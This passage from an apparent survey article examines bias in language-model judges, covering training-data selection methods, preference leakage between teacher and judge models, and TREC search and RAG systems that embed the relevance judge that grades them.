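Deita's models also improved on average on tests scored with answer keys, but LLaMA-1, which gained the least when GPT-4 was the judge, gained the most on these tests. Most of that gain comes from a 13-point increase on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the other two models gained 0.1 and 3.2 points. LLaMA-2 gained almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but got worse on two of the other three tests. Answer-key tests and open-ended chat measure different skills, so some mismatch would be normal even with a perfect judge.

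Liu and colleagues also ran a blind human comparison with random selection, which is rare in this literature. Four fellow researchers compared answers to 100 prompts from two LLaMA-1 models, one trained on 6,000 examples chosen by Deita and the other on 6,000 chosen at random. Deita's model won 34% of the comparisons, tied 43% and lost 23%, a win rate of 55.5% if ties count as half. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The result is weak evidence of a real gain, but it can't be used to work out how much of the gain measured by GPT-4 was inflation, because GPT-4 judged different prompts in a different way.

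In SelectLLM (Parkar, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a varied batch of instructions that have no answers yet and picks the ones most worth answering. Parkar and colleagues used it to choose 3,000 examples from the human-written dataset Dolly, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are corrected for answer length.

| Selector | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
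|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.44 | 4.00% |
| AlpaGasus (ChatGPT ratings) | 5.69 | 4.76% |
| SelectLLM with GPT-3.5 | 6.12 | 6.72% |
| SelectLLM with Llama 3.1 70B | 3.36 | 4.75% |
| SelectLLM with Gemma 2 27B | 5.00 | 4.32% |

Both benchmarks use GPT-4 models as judges, and the GPT selector did best on both. This could be due to a home advantage or to Llama and Gemma being worse at selecting data. Having a Llama or Gemma judge score the same models could have distinguished between these explanations, using the home-advantage formula. The Llama result also looks unstable, since it is far below random on one benchmark and above random on the other.

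Two other comparisons give less support to the GPT selector's lead. When Parkar and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on selected Dolly data, the overlap between its outputs and the human-written answers rose only from 0.260 to 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them also compared SelectLLM with AlpaGasus on 50 prompts, and SelectLLM won 38%, tied 27% and lost 35%. Fifty prompts are too few to rule out a real difference, but on AlpacaEval 2 the gap between these two methods was nearly as large as the gap between SelectLLM and random selection.

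### Random and longest-response baselines

Liu and colleagues did not reproduce the AlpaGasus gain when they tried the method on their own data pool. Because of the cost, they had ChatGPT rate only 50,000 random examples, then trained a model on the 6,000 it rated highest. The model scored 5.61 on MT-Bench, against 5.84 for random data, and 71.2% on AlpacaEval, against 73.9%. GPT-4 therefore rated the model trained on random data above the one trained on ChatGPT's selection. A selector that gives most examples the same score can't separate good ones from bad, even if it belongs to the same family as the judge.

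Choosing the longest answers can work almost as well as using Deita's quality scorer. In a second, lower-quality pool of 100,000 examples, the longest answers gave an MT-Bench score of 5.65, compared with 5.67 for the quality scorer and 4.93 for random selection. In the better pool, the gap was wider, with 6.19 for the quality scorer and 5.94 for the longest answers.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, compared selecting training data by length with selecting it by GPT-3.5's ratings. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and, separately, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 rated highest. The longest-answer model won 67.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost 15.8%. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 71.9% and lost 7.3%. The two models scored about the same on answer-key tests, at 54.1% and 54.4%. GPT-3.5 had given most of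 the longest answers only 3.5 points, too low to be selected, yet GPT-4, from the same model family, preferred the model trained on them.

GPT-4's verdict may partly reflect a bias toward long answers. The model trained on long answers wrote 225 tokens on average, and its rival wrote 100. When Zhao and colleagues used prompts to bring the lengths closer together for two Mistral models, to 158 and 143 tokens, the longest-answer model's lead under GPT-4 shrank from 67% against 15% to 45% against 32%. They conclude that length bias doesn't explain their results. Some of the lead does remain, but most of it disappeared, though asking a model to be brief may also have made its answers worse. Human raters preferred the longest-answer model 71% of the time, but they compared it with a model trained on all of Alpaca, not with the ChatGPT-filtered one.

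*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that models trained on long answers beat those trained on random, quality-scored or diverse data in every comparison. The paper reports win scores, so a judge's preference for length could have contributed to this result too.

A further test pits Deita against a filter that uses no judge. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) compares how predictable an answer is to a language model with and without the instruction. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, define it as

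IFD = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text poorly. The filter keeps examples with a high IFD, as long as it is below 1. Small changes in wording can change the score a lot. Fu and colleagues saw it drop sharply when they changed "average" to "mean" in one arithmetic question. Even so, Han and Huang found that IFD beat Deita on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model is the judge, while Deita beat IFD on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with answer keys. If the judge strongly favoured Deita's data because a model trained on ChatGPT's output chose it, these results should have been reversed.

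Random selection is hard to beat even where no language model judges the result. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five measures of example difficulty, and random sampling often gave better validation accuracy. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that when selecting from about a million examples, most methods in which a model scores its own training data had no significant advantage over random selection. They left out filters that rely on GPT-4 or ChatGPT because scoring so much data would have cost too much, so it is unclear whether Deita's gain would hold at that scale.

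Deita's gain over random data is better supported than AlpaGasus's, since tests scored against answer keys also support it, as do human ratings, though more weakly. But none of these experiments compared related and unrelated selectors under both related and unrelated judges. The best evidence on lineage comes from a study of models that write training data.

### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for when a model writes a student model's training answers and a related model then judges the student. They took 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had three teacher models answer all of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They used the pretrained versions of both students because the instruction-tuned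 versions might already have learnt from another teacher.

The students then competed in pairs on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. For teachers A and B, write W_AB for the win rate that judge B gives to A's student, and M_A for the average of the win rates that both judges give to A's student. The preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

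The score is the average percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two judges. The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini got these results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each teacher picked its own student as the winner. The students' averages are M_A = 45.95 and M_B = 54.05, and each teacher rated its own student 9.15 points above that student's average. The score is ½ × (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05), or 18.4%. The home-advantage formula gives 18.3 points for the same table. The two measures are nearly equal when the students are closely matched, so in that case a score of 18% means that changing the judge moves the win rate by about 18 points.

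| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. They changed little between repeated runs but more when the judge's prompt was reworded. With a rewritten prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and LLaMA rose from −1.5% to 4.5%. Differences of a few points between conditions are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

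The near-zero result for GPT-4o and LLaMA is hard to explain by lineage alone. As in the other pairs, each model judged a student trained entirely on that model's answers, but neither favoured its student. The two models may reward the same features. Errors that two judges share don't show up in a comparison between them, so both could still overrate both students.

Similar taste doesn't fully explain the scores, which depend as much on which models are used as on whether they are related. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge, LLaMA and Claude also scored close to zero (−3.5% and 0.9%), while GPT-4o and Claude scored 10.4% and 11.7%. If LLaMA shared its taste with both GPT-4o and Claude, that pair should have scored close to zero too. Some teachers may also have a more recognisable style than others, which would give their students more to copy.

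### How the effect changes with lineage and training method

Li and colleagues next varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. To save money, they did this only for the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini.

| Tie between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
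| Inheritance, same instructions | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, a student fine-tuned on a teacher's answers wrote the training data for a second student, which the teacher then judged. The teacher's preference was nearly as strong for this second student as for one trained directly on its answers, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 it was stronger. This matters because developers often build datasets from the output of open models without knowing which commercial model those models learnt from.

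In the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, and other models from the same companies judged it. The score was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the models that wrote the data. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. One explanation for the drop is that the older judges are less closely related to the models that wrote the data, but they are also weaker, and a judge that makes more random errors shows every preference less strongly, including an unfair one.

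The training method made at least as much difference, again for the same pair:

| How the teacher influenced the student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Training on the teacher's preferences | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The middle row is the closest the study comes to selection by a judge. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on data written by people. The model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and the teacher chose the better one. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The student learnt from nothing the teacher wrote, so the teacher's preferences could influence it only through those choices.

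A score of 5.2% suggests that selecting data passes on much less of a judge's preferences than generating it. The score is also only slightly above the 4.5% for the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair under a different prompt, so the true effect might be close to zero. But choosing between two answers is mild selection. AlpaGasus kept 18% of its pool and Deita as little as 2%, and a stricter filter increases the inflation along with the real gain. A filter can also select text that other models wrote in the style the judge prefers, even if the student might never have produced such text itself.

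AlpaGasus used a selector and a judge from different series of the same model family, and the selector only chose examples. Both conditions are associated with weaker bias, so a large bias is unlikely, although nobody has measured the two together. Another OpenAI model wrote the answers in the dataset, but this affects the models trained on the filtered and random subsets alike, so its effect should mostly cancel when GPT-4 compares them. It doesn't cancel when GPT-4 compares either one with a model trained on human-written or Gemini-written text.

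Mixing other data with the teacher's text reduces preference leakage but does not eliminate it. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's text with human-written answers or with answers from many other models. The preference leakage score fell roughly in proportion as the teacher's share shrank, and they found no safe threshold. Smaller students generally had higher scores, but the trend was uneven. Among Qwen2.5 students, for example, the score was 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% at 3 billion and 27.9% at 14 billion.

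### What the judge responds to

Li and colleagues found that teachers favoured their students without being able to identify them. They asked each teacher whether a given answer came from a model trained on its output and, in a separate test, which of two answers did. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, where guessing would give about 50%. Telling a judge to ignore where an answer came from is therefore unlikely to help.

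The students' answers carry a recognisable trace of their teachers. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learnt to identify which of the three teachers had trained the student that wrote an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Li and colleagues tested which features matter by having another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Each version removed one kind of feature. They replaced Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

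| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, and cut it by less than a quarter for LLaMA and Gemini. Li and colleagues conclude that judges respond to style and formatting more than to wording. For GPT-4o and Gemini, though, changing only the wording removed more than a third of the score. Any rewriting by Qwen makes the two students' answers more alike, which may account for part of each reduction. A substantial score also remained in every version for both pairs with a large effect, so differences in content may also contribute.

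The effect was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and programming. Mathematical questions usually have a single correct answer, so a judge has less opportunity to favor answers written in a familiar style.

### Whether related answers are simply better

A judge that prefers its own or a relative's answers may be right that they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in the title of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. A strong model tends both to write good answers and to judge well, so it could rank its own answers first without bias. The same argument applies to students, because the best teacher may well produce the best student.

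Comparing two judges on the same answers addresses the simplest objection, that a judge favors its relative's student because that student is better. If GPT-4o's student were better, Gemini should also have rated it higher. Awuni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2026 and found that judges still somewhat favored their own family.

Part of each judge's preference for its own student could still be sound judgment about content. Suppose GPT-4o correctly answers some factual questions that Gemini gets wrong, and vice versa, and each student repeats its teacher's answers. Each judge will then favour its own student on the questions where the teachers disagree. The leakage score will be positive, even though one of the two judges will be right on every such question with one correct answer. The small effect on mathematics and the results of the rewriting test suggest that this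 isn't the main cause of the preference, but they can't exclude it.

The leakage score can't show how much of a judge's preference is error, because it compares the judge with another judge rather than with people. In the earlier example, suppose human raters would prefer GPT-4o's student in w% of comparisons. GPT-4o prefers its own student in 55.1%, which is 55.1 − w points too high. Gemini prefers its own student in 63.2%, where human raters would do so in (100 − w)%, so its figure is w − 36.8 points too high. The two errors add up to 18.3 points whatever w is. If w is 46, both judges overstate their own students by about 9 points, but if w is 55, nearly all of the error is Gemini's.

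Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students on 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. Compared with those votes, Gemini showed the most bias towards its own students, GPT-4o showed less and LLaMA showed the least. This suggests that the errors in the example are unequal, although 100 questions are too few to estimate the shares precisely.

Public leaderboards offer a rough comparison with human votes. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, while LMArena ranks models by its users' votes. Li and colleagues found that AlpacaEval placed three Vicuna models, whose training data included conversations with ChatGPT, an average of 1.33 positions higher than LMArena did. It placed the GPT-4 judge itself one position higher. Gaps this small for four models could easily have other causes, such as the different questions the two leaderboards use.

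### Human labels and contextual calibration

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on three datasets in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. They picked pairs in which one answer came from a student of the GPT family, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. They then measured *error bias*:

error bias = (share of the student's losses that the judge counts as wins) − (share of the student's wins that the judge counts as losses)

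Human judgments determine the wins and losses here. Suppose GPT-4 preferred the student's answer in 38 of 100 pairs where people rejected it, and rejected the student's answer in 20 of another 100 pairs where people preferred it. The error bias is then 38 − 20 = 18 points. A judge that makes many mistakes, but equally in both directions, scores zero.

GPT-4's actual error bias was 17.8. The measure counts only disagreements with people, so to the extent that the human labels are reliable, the bias can't be explained by the related answers being better. This doesn't establish that lineage caused the bias, because Vicuna's answers might have features that most language models overrate. In that case, an unrelated judge would make the same errors. Running an unrelated judge on the same pairs would show how much of the 17.8 is specific to the GPT family.

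Li and colleagues tried five remedies:

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouring related answers | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases (auto-calibration) | 20.7 |
| A separate correction for each kind of case (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

The warning did not help, as one would expect if the judge can't recognise its students. It is more surprising that paraphrasing failed, because rewriting had reduced the leakage score in the earlier experiment. The two tests used different models and measures, and GPT-4's errors here may depend less on style.

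Both forms of calibration adjust the judge's probabilities instead of its instructions. Auto-calibration estimates a single bias from held-out comparisons and shifts every later verdict by that amount. Contextual calibration estimates the bias from held-out comparisons similar to the one at hand, so it can correct much more for some kinds of question than for others. Auto-calibration made matters worse, which suggests that the bias varies considerably between cases.

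Contextual calibration needs suitable held-out comparisons, and new ones when the judge or the type of student changes. The fall from 17.8 to 7.3 doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts, because a correction can lower error bias by adding mistakes against the student as well as by removing mistakes in its favour. Anyone applying the method should therefore also check the judge's overall agreement with people. Li and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they tested the method only on one judge's comparisons of finished answers. Whether it would correct the reported gain of a filter like Deita is unknown.

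## Search systems that contain the judge that grades them

A search engine and a relevance judge do almost the same job. Both estimate how well each document answers a query, but the engine sorts the documents by that estimate and the judge reports it as a grade. A developer can therefore easily put the judge inside the search engine, so that the same scorer orders the results and grades them. Search evaluation has long used human grades, so researchers can check how this affects the scores.

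### How researchers score search systems

A *relevance judgment* is a grade for one document on one query. For more than 30 years, the US standards agency NIST has run TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where teams search the same documents with the same queries. Each team submits *runs*, each of which contains a ranked list of documents for every query. Assessors can't read millions of documents, so NIST has them grade only a pool of the top results from the runs.

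The usual score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards a run for putting highly graded documents near the top. A document's grade counts in full at rank 1 and for less further down:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the rank. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the NDCG, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a run's first three documents have grades of 3, 0 and 2, and nothing else is relevant. Its DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order would score 3 + 1.26 = 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94. NDCG@20 counts only the first 20 ranks.

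To compare two judges, researchers rank all the runs by each judge's NDCG and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings, the measure that Wu and colleagues applied to translation rankings. Tau is the share of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With a tau of 0.89, the rankings differ on about 5.5% of pairs, and with a tau of 0.5, on 25%.

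### The case for automatic grading

The dispute centres on UMBRELA, a judge released as an open reproduction of a relevance judge from Microsoft's search engine Bing (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, *UMBRELA*, 2024). It prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to consider what the searcher wants, how well a passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to grade the passage from 0 to 3.

The same group tested UMBRELA in the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system has found. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) covers the search stage, with 77 runs from 19 teams. The organisers had collected the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance grades for them. NIST assessors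 graded the pools for 27 queries without seeing UMBRELA's grades. On those queries, the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's grades and the ranking based on the assessors' grades had a tau of 0.890 for NDCG@20 and 0.944 for NDCG@100. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for comparing whole systems.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. UMBRELA graded all 301 queries in the time assessors took to grade a small fraction of them, and a larger sample reduces the effect of chance. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but leniency that applies equally to every system doesn't change their ranking. Letting assessors use UMBRELA's help didn't noticeably improve agreement with fully manual grading, although each arrangement covered different queries, which could hide a benefit.

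Human grades also contain errors. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA gave it the lowest, and the researchers agreed with UMBRELA's grade. They had no budget for a second assessor on the same queries, so the tau between two human panels is unknown.

The agreement is weaker for single queries, where tau was only 0.553, than for averages. It can also depend on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) found that automatic and human grades ranked systems similarly by NDCG but not by precision or recall in the top ten results.

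### Agreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the TREC data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that tau across all systems overstates how well a judge agrees with human assessors, because weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors ranked 24% of pairs in opposite orders. This disagreement matters because researchers mostly use such scores to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

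Some of this drop would occur with any judge. The best systems have similar scores, and 27 queries are too few to separate them reliably, so two human panels would probably also disagree more about the top 20 than about the whole field. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge the noise, but they consider the evidence too weak to justify giving up human grades. They point out that in 2023 Faggioli and colleagues found a tau of 0.86 with the older GPT-3.5 and still warned against abandoning human grades.

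Their second piece of evidence is a run that Clarke's team built to mislead an automatic judge. The team pooled documents from 15 preliminary rankings, then ordered them using grades from GPT-4o and a language model's pairwise comparisons of the best ones. The run ranked 5th when UMBRELA judged it and 28th when the assessors did. This is only one run, but the team designed it in advance to mislead the judge, so it wasn't simply picked out afterwards as the oddest of 77 results. The team's grading prompt was not UMBRELA's, so using the same underlying model was apparently enough to produce a large gap.

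Another of the team's runs did better. Re-sorting the organisers' baseline by a language model's grades moved it from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. A judge inside a search system can therefore improve the system's results about as much by people's grades as by an automatic judge's.

### Re-ranking every system with UMBRELA

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a year in which every team adopts UMBRELA. They sorted the documents in each 2024 run by UMBRELA's grades, leaving ties in their original order. They scored the new runs once with the assessors' grades and once with the same UMBRELA grades used for sorting.

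The re-ranking did help, because scores improved consistently under the assessors' grades. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA and only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors. Not all of this gap is inflation, because two sets of grades can give different NDCG scores even for an ordinary run. Measuring the inflation would require comparing each system's gain over its original run under both judges.

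The rankings also diverged:

| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The largest measured change is in the wider field, where the share of pairs that the two judges ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before any re-ranking. The negative tau for the top five is weak evidence because five systems form only ten pairs. The judges ordered seven of those pairs differently, and a random order would produce at least that much disagreement about one time in four.

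Re-ranking a run by UMBRELA's grades also removes much of what UMBRELA could measure. The run's UMBRELA score then depends only on how many highly graded documents it contains. Documents with the same grade can swap places without affecting the score, even if a person would find one of them far more useful. Such ties are common because UMBRELA uses only four grades.

The simulation is an extreme case of direct interference because the same grades both sort and score the documents, so even UMBRELA's one-off mistakes affect both the ranking and its score. A real team would have to run the judge itself and would probably get slightly different grades, but it could come close because UMBRELA's prompt is public and GPT-4o was commercially available.

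In the simulation, every team adopts the judge at once, which is also unrealistic. If only some teams adopted it, their systems would improve relative to the others, and UMBRELA scores would probably overstate their lead. The run that ranked 5th and 28th is the only direct evidence of this from TREC 2024.

### Judges that favour similar systems

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) provided the first experimental evidence that LLM judges favour search systems that also use language models. The Google DeepMind researchers used human-graded TREC data from 2019 and 2020, and included artificial rankers to test the judges under controlled conditions. The judges were significantly biased towards LLM-based rankers and had trouble detecting small differences between systems, even statistically significant ones. A preliminary test found no evidence of bias against AI-written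 documents.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight re-rankers from three families as judges. A re-ranker is a model that re-sorts the results of a faster search method. The researchers used the re-rankers' yes-or-no verdicts, or a cut-off on their scores, as relevance grades. These judges did as well as UMBRELA or better in about 40 to 50% of comparisons with human grades, which supports the view that ranking and judging are the same task.

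Each judge then scored all eight re-rankers and BM25, a classic keyword-matching method. The judges rated their own re-ranker highest, then others in the same family, then the rest. A judge's high rating of its own re-ranker is almost automatic, since the same model's scores determine both the order and the grades. The higher ratings within a family are more informative, and they match the ordering that Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models. All eight re-rankers were trained on the same dataset, so even those from different families aren't independent.

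Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that lineage doesn't always predict a judge's preferences. They compared their system's reports with those of the organisers' baseline on 20 queries, using three OpenAI models as judges. Their system won 17.5% of comparisons with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, 25% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 45% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The baseline used Sol, so self-preference may have lowered the system's win rate with Sol as the judge, although 20 queries is a small sample.

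In a larger test by the same team, however, Luna showed no sign of favouring its own writing. With Luna as the judge, a report-writing system that used Luna beat the baseline on only 11% of 119 queries, while four systems that used Sol beat it on 84 to 91%. In the official results for 17 queries, the Luna system scored 0.831 and beat two of the four Sol systems. Those results used a different measure, the share of a human-written list of essential points that each report covered.

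The official results don't settle which reports were best either. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided whether a report covered each point on a list. It gave one of the Sol systems higher coverage than a system using the open model GLM-5, yet human assessors preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of the 17 queries. The judge may have favoured a related model, or the assessors may have valued something the list left out. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read on every query. On a second set of queries, with different instructions, assessors tended to prefer the Sol system, but that difference could be due to chance.

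### When a system knows how it will be graded

Relevance grades are not enough to evaluate a report from a RAG system, so evaluators often write a list of *nuggets*, short facts that a good report should contain, and a language model checks which ones appear. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system knows parts of this evaluation. It used 19 report requests from TREC 2024, for which assessors had written the nuggets without help from a language model. The same Llama 3.3 model wrote and judged the reports.

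When the system could use the judge's prompts to discard sentences with unsupported citations, its citation score from the judge rose by 18 to 20%. When it knew the nuggets, the share of nuggets it covered rose by 44 to 59%. The best versions with access to both the prompts and the nuggets scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all the measures.

Knowing the nuggets is like having the answer key, so that part of the gain resembles test-set contamination more than shared preferences. But a system may be able to guess nuggets without seeing the list. The researchers' system guessed at least one this way, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay. If a language model drafts the nuggets, a system that plans its reports with a similar model will probably guess many more.

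The researchers doubt that the near-perfect scores reflect real quality, but they didn't test this with human ratings. They read two reports on one topic and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, though one researcher found the citations in the tuned report more trustworthy.

Early results from TREC 2025 include some evidence from human checks. In one track, filtering citations with the judge's procedure raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored 0.97 or more. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the human checks showed differences between methods that were almost absent from the automatic scores of the filtered versions.

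### Whether a judge's validation expires

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz combines these findings to argue that a trusted judge becomes unreliable when developers build it into the systems it grades. Researchers first validate the judge by showing that it agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then use it as a re-ranker or a filter for training data because it improves their systems. The new systems therefore share the judge's errors, which the systems used in the validation did not. The earlier agreement with people no longer shows that the judge can rank the new systems, but nobody notices because the leaderboard still looks normal.

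UMBRELA agreed well with human assessors across the 2024 runs, few of which contained a judge like it, and adding it to those runs improved their results by human judgment. The simulation shows that this agreement could weaken if every team adopted the judge. Whether that happens in practice depends on how many teams adopt it and how closely their copies match the official one.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It reports grades from NIST assessors for 22 queries and from an ensemble of five models by OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sets of grades again ranked the 46 runs similarly, with the same ten runs at the top and the same runs in first and second place. Within the top ten, 11 of the 45 pairs were ordered differently, a tau of 0.51.

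That is the same tau as for the top 20 in 2024, which was a similar share of a larger field. Among the top 20 in 2025, it was about 0.81. The organisers' own entry, which used a re-ranker built on Alibaba's Qwen3, ranked seventh with both the ensemble and the assessors, even though the ensemble included a Qwen3 model. So automatic grading had not visibly deteriorated after a year, but the judge, query style and grading scale had all changed, so this doesn't show how the original UMBRELA would have performed.

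By 2026 at least one team had built UMBRELA into its entry. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave UMBRELA grades from two small open models about half the weight in their ranking. They submitted a document if either model graded it 2 or higher. The official evaluation also counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was 2 or higher. If the two models' grades had matched the official ones, nearly every submitted document would have counted as relevant, but only 45.5% did.

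Different models can give very different grades with the same prompt. On the team's development data, one of its two models graded 76% of documents 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 graded only 49% that high. Clarke's misleading run used the same model as the official judge but a different prompt, and it gained far more when UMBRELA graded it than when people did. Irankhah and colleagues used the official prompt, presumably with different models from the official judge's, and scored far below perfect. These are only two cases, but they suggest that sharing a model matters more than sharing a prompt. We can't tell from the 2026 result how much the team's score was inflated, because the paper has no human relevance grades for the same documents.

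A judge's preferences can also enter a system through training. Zendel and colleagues used a search agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna to collect evidence for the 2026 queries, then trained their retrieval model on the passages the agent kept. On held-out queries, NDCG@10 rose from 0.751 to 0.793 when the agent's choices counted as correct. On 22 queries from 2025, with scores averaged over three versions of the relevance judge, it rose only from 0.713 to 0.720. The two tests used different queries and documents, but one would expect a larger gain on the agent's own choices if the retriever had learnt some of the agent's peculiarities.

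### Whether ensembles and hidden prompts help

Dietz argues that the usual safeguards (using several judges, varying their prompts or hiding their labels) don't solve the problem, because developers can build the same measures into their systems. The University of New Hampshire's plain-language version, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, adds that judges from different developers still share training text. Neither secrecy nor using several judges makes the evaluation fully independent, but the claim that these measures lose their benefit once developers adopt them goes too far.

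A developer who imitates a hidden prompt can't reproduce the exact errors it causes. In the worked example from the first section, that alone cuts the share of the reported gain that isn't real from a half to a third. *Insider Knowledge* also supports secrecy, since it recommends blind evaluation and treats knowledge of the nuggets as the greatest threat. But hiding a prompt gives only limited protection, since Clarke's run misled UMBRELA without using UMBRELA's wording.

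An ensemble of judges can help even if a system copies all of it. Suppose five judges each have a stable error with variance 0.5, half of which is shared by all five and half of which is independent. Averaging their scores leaves the shared part at 0.25 but reduces the independent part to 0.05, for a total of 0.30. If true quality has a variance of 1, the share of the gain that isn't real falls from 33% to 23%. The system should also improve, as translations did when Kovacs and colleagues chose them with a mixture of metrics. The remaining inflation comes mostly from the shared errors, which adding more judges of the same kind doesn't reduce.

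In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz and colleagues recommended an ensemble in which several models vote on each document's relevance and evaluators ignore the vote of any model related to the system under test. This would remove the closest ties between judge and system, but evaluators would need to know which models each system used and which models influenced its training data. Nick Craswell, one of the paper's authors, had also worked on the 2024 UMBRELA study.

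Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments in every evaluation cycle, arguing that human judgment can't become a system component in the same way. This is only partly true of old judgments, since developers already train translation metrics and image scorers on past human ratings. No system can learn in advance from judgments of new outputs, but these judgments still have to cover enough queries to be useful. In 2024, NIST's assessors graded 27 queries, which were too few to settle the order of the best systems.

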